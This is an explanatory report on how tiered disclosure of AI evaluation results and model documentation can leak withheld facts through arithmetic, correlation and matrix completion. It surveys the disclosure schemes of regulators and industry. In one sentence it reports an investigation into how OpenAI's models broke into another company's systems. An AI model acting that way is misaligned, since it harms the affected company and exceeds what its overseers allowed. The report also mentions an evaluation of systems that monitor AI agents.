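# How tiered disclosure of AI evaluation results and documentation leaks withheld facts

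## What is tiered disclosure, and how can it leak when nobody breaks a rule?

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different versions of the same information. In artificial intelligence, that information is mostly what a company or an outside tester has learned about a model. The public reads a summary, trusted experts see more, and a government agency may see everything. A tier is a group of readers who receive the same version. A withheld fact is one that the publisher does not intend a given tier to learn.

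Tiered disclosure can leak a withheld fact even if nobody steals, hacks or breaks a promise. A reader can work out the fact from the material they were allowed to see, using arithmetic or educated guessing. Computer scientists call this the inference problem. *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* (Chen, 2005) recounts that they first met it in statistical databases, such as those of census bureaus. From the early 1980s, they also met it in systems with multilevel security, which keep classified information from users whose clearance is too low. No published work seems to apply the methods developed for this problem directly to AI test results, so this report applies them by analogy. Model X, the AI system in the worked example, and its scores are invented.

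### Results, system cards and tiers

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest result consists of a model, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) and a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flat form hides the structure of almost every current benchmark. A mathematics score may pool algebra, geometry and number theory. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, combines six separate benchmarks. Safety suites have a score for each category of risk. A headline score therefore often combines smaller scores, some of which readers may also see.

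Developers collect such results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call these documents "model reports" and drew up a standard, STREAM, for presenting tests of dangerous capabilities in them, beginning with chemistry and biology. They argue that to trust the results, outsiders need to know what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the outcome shaped the developer's decisions.

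Publishing everything would serve that purpose best, but it would sometimes be dangerous. Suppose a tester finds a way to make a particular model produce hazardous biological information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from an industry association, would share that detail only with those who can act on it. The developer can fix the weakness, and a national security agency can prepare for its misuse. Ordinary members of the public can do neither, and someone malicious could exploit the weakness.

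A regulator may also have powers and duties that the public lacks. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted the level of detail a body receives to depend on its security clearance or legal mandate. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers evaluation results to government authorities, subject to confidentiality, but the reviewers found no commitment to give evaluation reports to the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing a company's internal results with outside evaluators helps them check its safety claims but also increases the risk to information security.

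### Opening a document and working something out

Access control, the usual protection for a tier, sets rules about who may open a document. Inference control deals with what readers can work out from the document once they have opened it.

*Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979) lists three assumptions behind access control: the system identifies its users correctly, no outsider can get the data by stealing tapes or tapping lines, and nobody can tamper with the record of who has which permission. A secret can still leak when all three hold, because access controls govern the stored object but not what happens to the information in it.

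In a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center (*NCSC Technical Report* 005), Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish direct disclosure, where an unauthorised person sees a classified item, from inference, where that person deduces it, usually with some doubt. They worry most about authorised users who are allowed to see only part of a system, which under tiered disclosure means everyone outside the top tier.

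### The missing score of Model X

Suppose that a developer runs four tests on Model X and counts them equally. It publishes the average, 70, and three of the scores: 80, 75 and 65. The fourth score goes to a regulator alone. Four scores with an average of 70 add up to 280, and the three public ones add up to 220, so any reader can compute

4 × 70 − (80 + 75 + 65) = 280 − 220 = 60.

The fourth score came from subtraction, and nobody opened the regulator's file to get it. Deleting the score from every computer would not have prevented this because, as Ashby and colleagues observe, an inference comes out the same whether or not the hidden data still exists. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) begins with the same kind of subtraction. If an engineering department has one female professor, subtracting the men's total salary from the total for all professors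 gives her salary.

This is exact disclosure: the reader derives the withheld value itself. Denning (1982), in the textbook *Cryptography and Data Security*, gives a definition that covers weaker cases too. Let q be the withheld fact, R the released material, and K the reader's outside knowledge, meaning anything the reader knows that did not come from the publisher's release. Disclosure occurs whenever

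H(q | K, R) < H(q | K),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) If the fourth score could be any whole number from 0 to 100 with equal chance, the reader starts with log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. After the subtraction none remain.

If the developer instead rounds the average to a whole number, with halves going up, the four scores add up to 278, 279, 280 or 281, and the missing one is 58, 59, 60 or 61. Two bits of uncertainty remain. This is partial disclosure, in which the reader can narrow the range of the withheld value or revise its probability.

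Bounds are only one form of it. If the developer publishes no average but mentions that Model X scored differently on every test, the reader can rule out 80, 75 and 65 for the fourth. Denning would call this a negative disclosure. Or suppose that nine in ten earlier models scored within five points of their third test result on the fourth test. A reader without the average would then put a 90% chance on a score between 60 and 70.

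The publisher's policy determines whether a narrowed range does any harm. Denning counts a fact as protected only if no reader can place it, with probability p or more, inside an interval of length k or less. A developer who set p at 95% and k at five points would have to reject the rounded average, because it lets a reader place the score with certainty within a three-point interval. The guess from earlier models would be acceptable. Denning notes that this criterion does not cover negative disclosure, so a developer who wants to stop readers from ruling out particular values needs a further rule.

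An inference channel is a way to derive a withheld fact from information that the reader is allowed to have. Chen defines it more narrowly, as the smallest set of data that makes the deduction possible. For Model X, that set contains the average, the three public scores, the number of tests and the fact that all four count equally. The result depends on this equal weighting, even though it looks like a harmless detail of method. If the fourth test counted for 40% of the average and the others for 20% each, the same published numbers would give a fourth score of 65 instead of 60. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that public reports explain how the evaluators calculated their numbers, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge the results. For Model X, that explanation would give readers what they still need to work out the withheld score.

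Channels also differ in how much the reader has to supply. If the weights are published, the subtraction is a proof, and Ashby and colleagues would class the channel as deductive. If the reader has to assume equal weights, the channel is abductive, meaning that the proof holds if the assumption is true. The guess from earlier models is a probabilistic channel, which the security literature treats as a problem when the likelihood of a forbidden inference exceeds an acceptable limit.

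Outside knowledge can turn a nearly safe release into an exact disclosure. Suppose the developer withholds two scores and publishes the other two, 80 and 75, along with the exact average of all four. The withheld scores add up to 125, so each lies between 25 and 100, which removes only about 0.4 of the reader's original 6.7 bits of uncertainty about either. But a university laboratory that ran the third test on Model X itself and got 65 can subtract that from 125 to find that the fourth score is 60. The developer cannot predict this from its own documents. Denning reports that many protective mechanisms assume the worst about what readers know, and Ashby and colleagues regard a general solution as impossible because nobody can account for all external knowledge and human reasoning.

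In practice, a laboratory like this may be rarer and less useful than the example suggests. Reuel and colleagues audited public reporting on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. If the outside score were 62 instead of 65, the laboratory would arrive at 63, which is three points too high, and might never notice the error. The audit covers only published scores, not those that competitors or contractors have measured and kept private.

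### Ways for a fact to get out

Subtraction is the simplest way to recover a withheld fact, but there are others. Correlation lets a reader predict a withheld score from published ones, if models that do well on one test tend to do well on another. Aggregation combines individually harmless items into a collection that reveals something sensitive. The traditional example, which Ashby and colleagues repeat, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although its entries are not. Silence is evidence when a reader expected a disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one arrangement in which a developer may block an evaluator's findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement, so the public learns that a review took place and that its findings never appeared. Combination joins documents or tiers that are safe separately,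 as when one auditor has Model X's average, another has its three scores, and they share what they have.

That last danger grows when tiers do not nest, meaning that a higher tier does not see everything the tiers below it see. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also discussed giving different threat models to different audiences. Two readers at the same tier may then each have information the other lacks.

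### Four kinds of secret

Proposals for tiered disclosure tend to put the reasons for withholding information in a single list. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), for instance, proposes that researchers publish whatever does not materially raise "misuse, security, privacy, or legal risk". To study leaks, it helps to sort the withheld facts by what a reader could do with them.

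Hazardous detail is information that someone could use to cause harm, such as the name of the virus in a test question or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Even a hint of this information may be enough to help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum wants public reports to name the broad field of biology tested, but accepts that some groups will keep even the sub-field private, depending on what they found.

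Commercial facts, such as the training data, a company's in-house tests and the techniques that raise a model's score, are useful to competitors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats commercial confidentiality as a separate concern from information hazards but manages both with the same disclosure tiers. The same fact can raise both concerns. For example, the Frontier Model Forum keeps specifics of biological training data private both to prevent misuse and to protect proprietary interests. For commercial facts, the reader of concern is a rival laboratory, which brings far more outside knowledge to a system card than most members of the public do.

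Benchmark designers keep some test items secret because a test stops measuring ability once its answers circulate. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, released 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. Its designers then built two systems to cheat. One received the released cases and their reference answers along with each query, and the other was a small open model given extra training on 330 examples. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly lower on the private ones. The designers produced this gap deliberately, so the experiment measures how far leaked items can distort a score and is not evidence that any commercial model has cheated.

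The secret may be the result itself, such as a score or the fact that a model has crossed a danger threshold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that companies have a motive to publish good results because they help sales. It also found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities.

A defence against one kind of leak may not stop another. Blacking out the name of a virus in a sample question does not stop readers from working out Model X's missing score, and rounding the average does not hide the content of any test question. For dangerous prompts, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing aggregate results and controlling access to the details. This is sensible because publishing the exact prompts would make misuse easier and let developers train on the test. If the secret is a score, however, a reader can use the public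 aggregate to work it out by subtraction.

Delaying publication also helps with only some kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a set time such as twelve months. Publishing a patched vulnerability does little harm, but a test item still in use loses its value as soon as it is published, however long the delay.

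A rule for withholding information can reveal a secret result if the rule depends on that result. Under the Forum's guidelines, a report should normally name the models tested, but should omit the names if the evaluation found an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. The omission keeps attackers from knowing which model to try, but it also gives any reader who knows the guideline reason to suspect that the testers found such a vulnerability.

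## Who is shown what about AI models today?

Most rules and proposals for tiered disclosure of information about AI models date from 2025 and 2026. The European Union and two American states have written tiers into law, or into a code of practice attached to a law. An industry association, the White House and several groups of researchers have added voluntary schemes. These rules and schemes differ in who has access to each tier and in the kind of secret they protect.

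### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological safety tests sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Eleven are for the public, including the research question, the test design, the background of any human participants and the study's limitations. Testers should publish their full methods and results if they use a public benchmark. If the benchmark is private, they should publish the model's accuracy, one sample question without its dangerous details, and a general risk level, such as "medium" or "critical", before and after safeguards.

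Four more kinds of information go to trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, key vendors and other AI developers. These readers see complete threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), though they should see little of the threat model for the gravest threats. They also see detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to get better performance from the model. The last three kinds are specific vulnerabilities, the data used to train a model for biology tests, and private test datasets, which go only to those who can act on them.

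The middle tier includes rival developers, so the scheme protects hazardous details better than commercial facts. A company that shares its in-house benchmark with the trusted network may be giving it to competitors.

In the Frontier Model Forum's brief, how much to disclose depends on the test results for eight of the 18 kinds of information. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the public may learn little beyond the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need evidence to check the claim. Many experts also wanted developers to publish their techniques for getting stronger performance out of a model, but too few agreed for a consensus, so the brief suggests publishing only generalities, such as the hours spent.

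### The European Union's form and public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document their general-purpose models. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice can do so on the *Model Documentation Form*, where ticks beside each item show its intended readers. These can be the AI Office (the European Commission's enforcement body for these models), national authorities, and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems).

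A tick does not guarantee that anyone reads the item. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request its items, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. All recipients must keep the information confidential, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

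For several quantities, the form changes the precision along with the reader:

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
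| Training time | Days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Not included |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not included |
| Computation for a set task after training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not included |

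These tiers are not nested, because regulators do not receive everything that downstream providers do. The *Model Documentation Form* marks the maximum input size as information for the AI Office and downstream providers but not for national authorities. It marks the hardware needed to run the model as information for downstream providers only.

The last two rows of the table also undercut some of the rows above them. The exact number of parameters is for the AI Office, but a national authority could sometimes estimate it from the computation that the finished model needs for a set task. The form's example of such a task is generating 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. Take an invented model that falls in the range of 100 to 500 billion parameters. If the task needs 4.0 × 10¹⁶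 operations, the authority can calculate

4.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 2 × 10¹¹,

or about 200 billion parameters. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the form or the Code. It would give too low a total for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the AI Office might never pass on both items. Energy raises a similar problem. A developer that does not know its energy use may estimate it from its computing resources, and national authorities may see the method. With the method and the energy figure, they may be able to work backwards to a more precise figure for computation than the order of magnitude meant for them.

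The public gets a separate document about training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain, chiefly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. For each type of data, such as text or images, the developer gives the total size across all sources as one of three very broad ranges. It does not have to disclose the exact mix.

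The developer must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. A developer has to say little about licensed data, and it has to name a private dataset from another third party only if its use is already public knowledge.

For domains outside the list, the European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. This helps a newspaper find out about its own articles, but publishers who pooled their answers could identify some of the domains that the summary leaves out. In its notice, the Commission weighs trade secrets against the public interest for each section of the template separately, and this assessment does not cover the answers that developers give to individual publishers.

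### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may include these summaries in a system card.

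The company sends a separate summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, covering catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The company need not tell the public about these risks, and by default it gives the state only a summary.

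The California Legislature's text allows developers to redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction clause itself does not give outside readers a right to see that information.

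Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the Office of Emergency Services. The office or the attorney general may then share the reports with others, including the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Before sharing a report, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A fact can thus move from one tier to another after the developer reports it.

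New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law, because legislators replaced much of its text with the Californian version, though they kept several provisions of their own (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Like California's officials, the department may pass on incident reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). If a developer operates in both states, both governments could hold reports of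 the same incident and share them with different readers.

### Proposals from 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* deals with evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. It compares four ways to tell the public about their work:

- no information, even about whether the review took place
- a statement of who was reviewed, when and for what purpose
- a summary of the scope, main findings, limits on access and recommendations
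- a detailed report with the methods, evidence and unresolved questions

In all four cases the developer gets the full private findings. It should be easier to persuade a company to let evaluators in when the public sees less. But a bare statement that a review took place could mislead readers, who may take it as evidence that the company passed. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter.

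Two early assessments show how much the terms of an assessment affect what is published. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to test the systems that monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on that investigation, except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The evaluators discussed how significant the redactions were. METR's later report on several companies, which drew on the Anthropic visit, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

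*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes four levels of disclosure that researchers could use when publishing their own safety work. At L0, they publish their code, data, methods and aggregate results, as far as the law allows. At L1, they redact items such as dangerous prompts, and at L2, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders. At L3, they delay release until the risk falls, but immediately say what they are withholding and why.

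*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that a committee approve each restriction. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, although a company's own safety team could sometimes replace the outside expert. The members would record who could misuse the material, how bad the harm might be, whether redaction would help, which level applies, and when to review the decision. They would also sign a public log listing the categories withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new.

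Outside evaluators need a different kind of scheme because they must know enough about a model to test it well before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides what a developer could tell them into minimal, substantial and comprehensive information. For the developer's own tests, minimal information may be a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial information adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive information adds complete reports and transcripts. For training data, the minimal level might cover which topics the developer excluded, the substantial level what share of the data has dangerous uses, and the comprehensive level the full composition.

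*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* pairs these levels with increasing access to the model itself, which can also reveal withheld facts. Evaluators with middle-level access can see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The paper acknowledges that someone can analyse these numbers to work out parts of the model's design that the developer never disclosed. It mainly proposes limits on access, confidentiality agreements and monitoring, and says secure enclaves (protected hardware for running computations on private data) could be added later.

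*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models of how AI might cause a catastrophe. They favoured sharing the broad conclusions widely, but sharing detailed scenarios, parameters and some of the models' structure only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure would often be more useful to others than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reveals a risk before a fix exists. The workshop did not list what belongs in each tier, so its call for tiering needs further work before anyone could apply it.

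### The confidential White House framework

The US federal government withholds more information than any of these proposals would. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By the start of August, the White House had finished a framework for evaluating the models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework or indicated when it might.

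Here the public can see neither the standards nor the scores. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework so the public could see how the government interprets the law.

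An August column in Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to release the framework's details, and partly defended the decision. The columnist accepted that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he argued that the government did not yet have much of a method to hide. He thought the framework's practical use was to give officials early notice of what new models could do, including in offensive hacking, which a government would want to keep private anyway. This argument supports hiding the findings more than it supports hiding the framework. A government could publish the procedure, the types of test and the list of participants without revealing what any model can do in a cyberattack.

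### Protection or concealment?

The case for tiered disclosure is strongest where a detail would help someone cause harm and few people need it to check a safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where a report gives people the idea of misusing AI in a particular way even if it contains no instructions. The European Commission accepts that trade secrets need protection but still requires disclosure where people need information to exercise their rights. Tiers can also let some outsiders see more, since a developer that would refuse to publish its test transcripts might show them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

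Critics reply that the publisher usually decides what is dangerous or confidential, and also benefits from keeping bad news private. Existing company policies give them grounds for suspicion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its word. The scores measure only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. A reader who sees only a summary of an assessment carried out under a vague policy can check very little.

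The ladder's inventor shares this worry, even though his scheme allows withholding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that without a procedure for deciding what to restrict, an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". The paper's named committee and public log would make it harder to impose a restriction casually, but a bad one would still be possible because the lead researcher sits on the committee.

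Several proposals would limit what developers can redact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* endorses similarly narrow limits and adds that evaluators should keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Editorial control matters because "commercially sensitive" is a broad category. A finding that a company's safeguards fail half the time would be both unfavourable and bad for sales, so a developer applying the rule alone could call it commercially sensitive and remove it.

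California's law has a weaker version of the same protection. A company must explain its redactions, but only as far as secrecy allows, and it writes the explanation itself. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This should stop a public summary from directly contradicting the assessment behind it, but it is less clear whether the prohibition covers a summary that makes only accurate statements and omits the worst result.

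### Rules about combining what the tiers reveal

These disputes are about whether a publisher may withhold a particular item. A rule on inference across tiers would also require the publisher to consider, before releasing an item, what a reader could work out by combining it with other releases or with what readers in another tier know. None of the public schemes above appears to contain such a rule.

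Some rules and guidelines come close to preventing indirect leaks, but only from single statements. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to publish the research question only to the extent that it doesn't reveal hazardous information about the threat. It would also let the trusted network learn that a model has a weakness, as long as the information doesn't reveal which model or how to exploit it. California lets a company withhold part of its description of a redaction, because the description can expose the redacted fact. In each case the publisher checks one statement by itself, so a harmless research question and a harmless sample question could both pass even if together they identified the threat.

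The EU form reduces precision for some readers but has no step for comparing its rows, so it would not catch the parameter calculation above. The ladder's committee considers how someone might misuse the material it is restricting, but its five-part record has no entry for material already released. The proposed levels for outside evaluators include a warning about log-probabilities but no test that a developer could apply to a whole package of information. The four publication options for embedded assessments also lack such a test, as does MLCommons' practice of publishing totals while restricting the prompts behind them. New York's new office could write such a rule before or after its law takes effect in January. The White House framework might already have one, but nobody outside the process can check.

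## How well do published facts predict withheld ones?

Even if the developer publishes no average from which to subtract the known scores, a reader can estimate a withheld score from the model's public scores and how scores correlated across earlier models. That estimate may be off by several points and still reveal that the model has crossed a danger threshold. Technical documentation has a similar weakness. An approximate formula links a model's size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it, so a reader who knows two of these can estimate the third.

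### Why benchmark scores move together

Most benchmarks draw on the same basic abilities, such as following instructions, recalling facts and reasoning through several steps. When a developer trains a larger model on more data, these abilities tend to improve together, and so do the scores.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites studies that found this pattern in several collections of results. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and traced 85% of the variation in scores to a single factor. Burnell and colleagues needed three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) to describe 29 models on 27 tasks. In a third collection, Burnham found one axis of general capability and remaining variation that was specific to each developer.

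### What a correlation gives away

The correlation between two scores, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, knowing one score fixes the other exactly, and at 0 it gives no help in a straight-line prediction. Let s be the standard deviation of the withheld score across comparable models, which measures how widely their results differ. If a model's public score is z standard deviations above average, and both scores follow bell curves with a straight-line relationship, then

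best estimate of the withheld score = its mean + r × s × z

standard deviation that remains = s√(1 − r²).

As an invented example, suppose scores on a private test of hazardous skills have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, and the developer treats 50 as the danger threshold. Before seeing anything about Model X, a reader would give it a 25% chance of crossing the threshold. Then the developer publishes Model X's score on another test, and it is two standard deviations above average.

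| Correlation between the tests | Best estimate | Remaining standard deviation | Chance of a score above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 15 | 25% |
| 0.62 | 59 | 11.8 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 67 | 6.5 | over 99% |
| 0.97 | 69 | 3.6 | over 99.9% |

Even at a correlation of 0.62, which leaves most of the spread in the withheld score, the public score triples the reader's estimate of the chance that Model X crosses the threshold. If Model X had instead scored exactly average on the public test and the correlation were 0.9, that chance would fall from 25% to about 6%.

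The example also shows a gap in Denning's criterion, which counts a fact as protected if no reader can confidently place it inside a short interval. With a correlation of 0.9, a reader's best five-point interval would contain the withheld score only about 30% of the time, so a developer who set the limit at 95% would conclude that the score was safe. But the same reader would be more than 99% sure that Model X had crossed the threshold, which is probably the fact the developer cared about. A publisher therefore has to apply the criterion to the threshold result separately.

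Dangerous-capability results and overall capability can each help predict the other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues, noted early on that the two correlate, so publishing dangerous-capability results can inform competitors. A developer might release a hazard score for safety and give a rival a good estimate of how strong its unreleased model is.

### Filling in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks

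The formula above works with one public score. If a reader has thirty public scores and the results of eighty other models, matrix completion can combine them. It arranges the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and estimates the empty cells from the pattern in the filled ones.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built such a table in May 2026 from blog posts, system cards, technical reports and public leaderboards. They started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells had a score. They merged near-duplicates so that nobody could predict a model's score by copying it from a slightly different version. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the table.

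They found that the table is effectively "rank 2", meaning that two hidden numbers for each model and two for each benchmark capture most of the pattern. When they hid known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. In each block of the table they examined that had no gaps, two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation between models. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the complete blocks are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and two factors would almost always explain much of the variation between so few models.

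The first factor is general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and recent frontier models rank highest on it and small or old models lowest. The second factor separates coding and long-document tasks from web research and competition mathematics.

Their program, BenchPress, predicts a missing score in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score p to log(p ÷ (100 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On the new scale, going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%.
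2. It rescales each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
3. It predicts each cell as an overall level, plus an adjustment for the model, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Here u₁ and u₂ are the model's two hidden numbers, and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's. The program finds them by holding one set fixed while it solves for the other, then swapping, until the predictions fit the known scores closely.
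4. It converts the results back to ordinary scores.

To test the program, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

A small set of benchmarks, called probes, can be used to predict a model's other scores. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points across a model's results. A cheaper set, made up of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, two mathematics tests and a coding test, had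 a median error of 4.55 points. A developer would gain little by withholding a few of the best probes, since other benchmarks predict almost as well.

The probe figures slightly understate the method's error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the probes themselves as predictions with zero error and chose them using the same table on which they measured the error. The 4.6-point figure covers only hidden scores, so it better indicates how closely a reader could estimate a withheld score.

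### New models and rankings

A reader studying a new model has no data on later models, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more realistic test. They predicted scores for 27 models released between early and late 2025, using only models that came before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures also count the revealed scores as perfect predictions, which matters more when a model has few scores. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 in the table, so with ten revealed, almost half its results had no error by definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79, which makes it a fairer test. Its median error was 9.1 points with one score revealed, 7.0 with five and 5.7 with ten.

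Some withheld facts are rankings, such as whether a company's model beats its rival's on a private test. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Across all untied pairs, it was right 84% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying the top models, recovering about 72% of those in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

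Outside knowledge also helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5, a language model, to predict hidden scores from the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when the names were included. However, some of the hidden scores may have been in GPT-5.5's training data, which would not help it predict a score that was never published.

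### When prediction is unreliable

BenchPress's median error is 4.6 points, so half of its predictions miss by more than that, some by much more. Its prediction range must be about 27 points wide to capture the true score 90% of the time. If it predicted 60 for Model X on the hazard test, the range would run from 46.5 to 73.5, so a reader could not rule out a score below the threshold of 50 with 90% confidence.

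The program can also estimate which of its predictions are most reliable, partly by checking whether different prediction methods agree. The median error was 1.8 points in the 20% of cases it rated most reliable. A reader can therefore identify which withheld scores are likely to be predicted most accurately. The code and data are public, so this takes little expertise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations for good and bad predictions. Three benchmark characteristics mattered under both of their measures of error. Prediction was harder when models' scores varied widely, when few models had taken the test, and when no other benchmark correlated strongly with it. Prediction was easier for reasoning models, models with high scores, models with many known scores, and models that closely resembled another in the table. It was also easier when the table included recent models.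 Most of these conditions make it easier to predict withheld scores for a leading developer's latest reasoning model, unless that model resembles no other.

Hiding every other benchmark in the same category did not noticeably increase the prediction error, so a developer could not count on protecting a biology score by withholding its other biology scores. Removing all of a developer's other models had no consistent effect either. These results do not rule out an effect in either case.

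The number of other models with a known score on the withheld test may be the easiest of these conditions for a developer to control. In a separate experiment on well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many other models' scores they gave the program. The range needed to capture 80% of results was 32 points wide with five known scores and 23 with twenty. With none, the program would have no column to complete. A new private test therefore has some protection, but loses it as the developer publishes results for more models. The table already includes one test whose name marks it as internal, "Internal API IF Hard".

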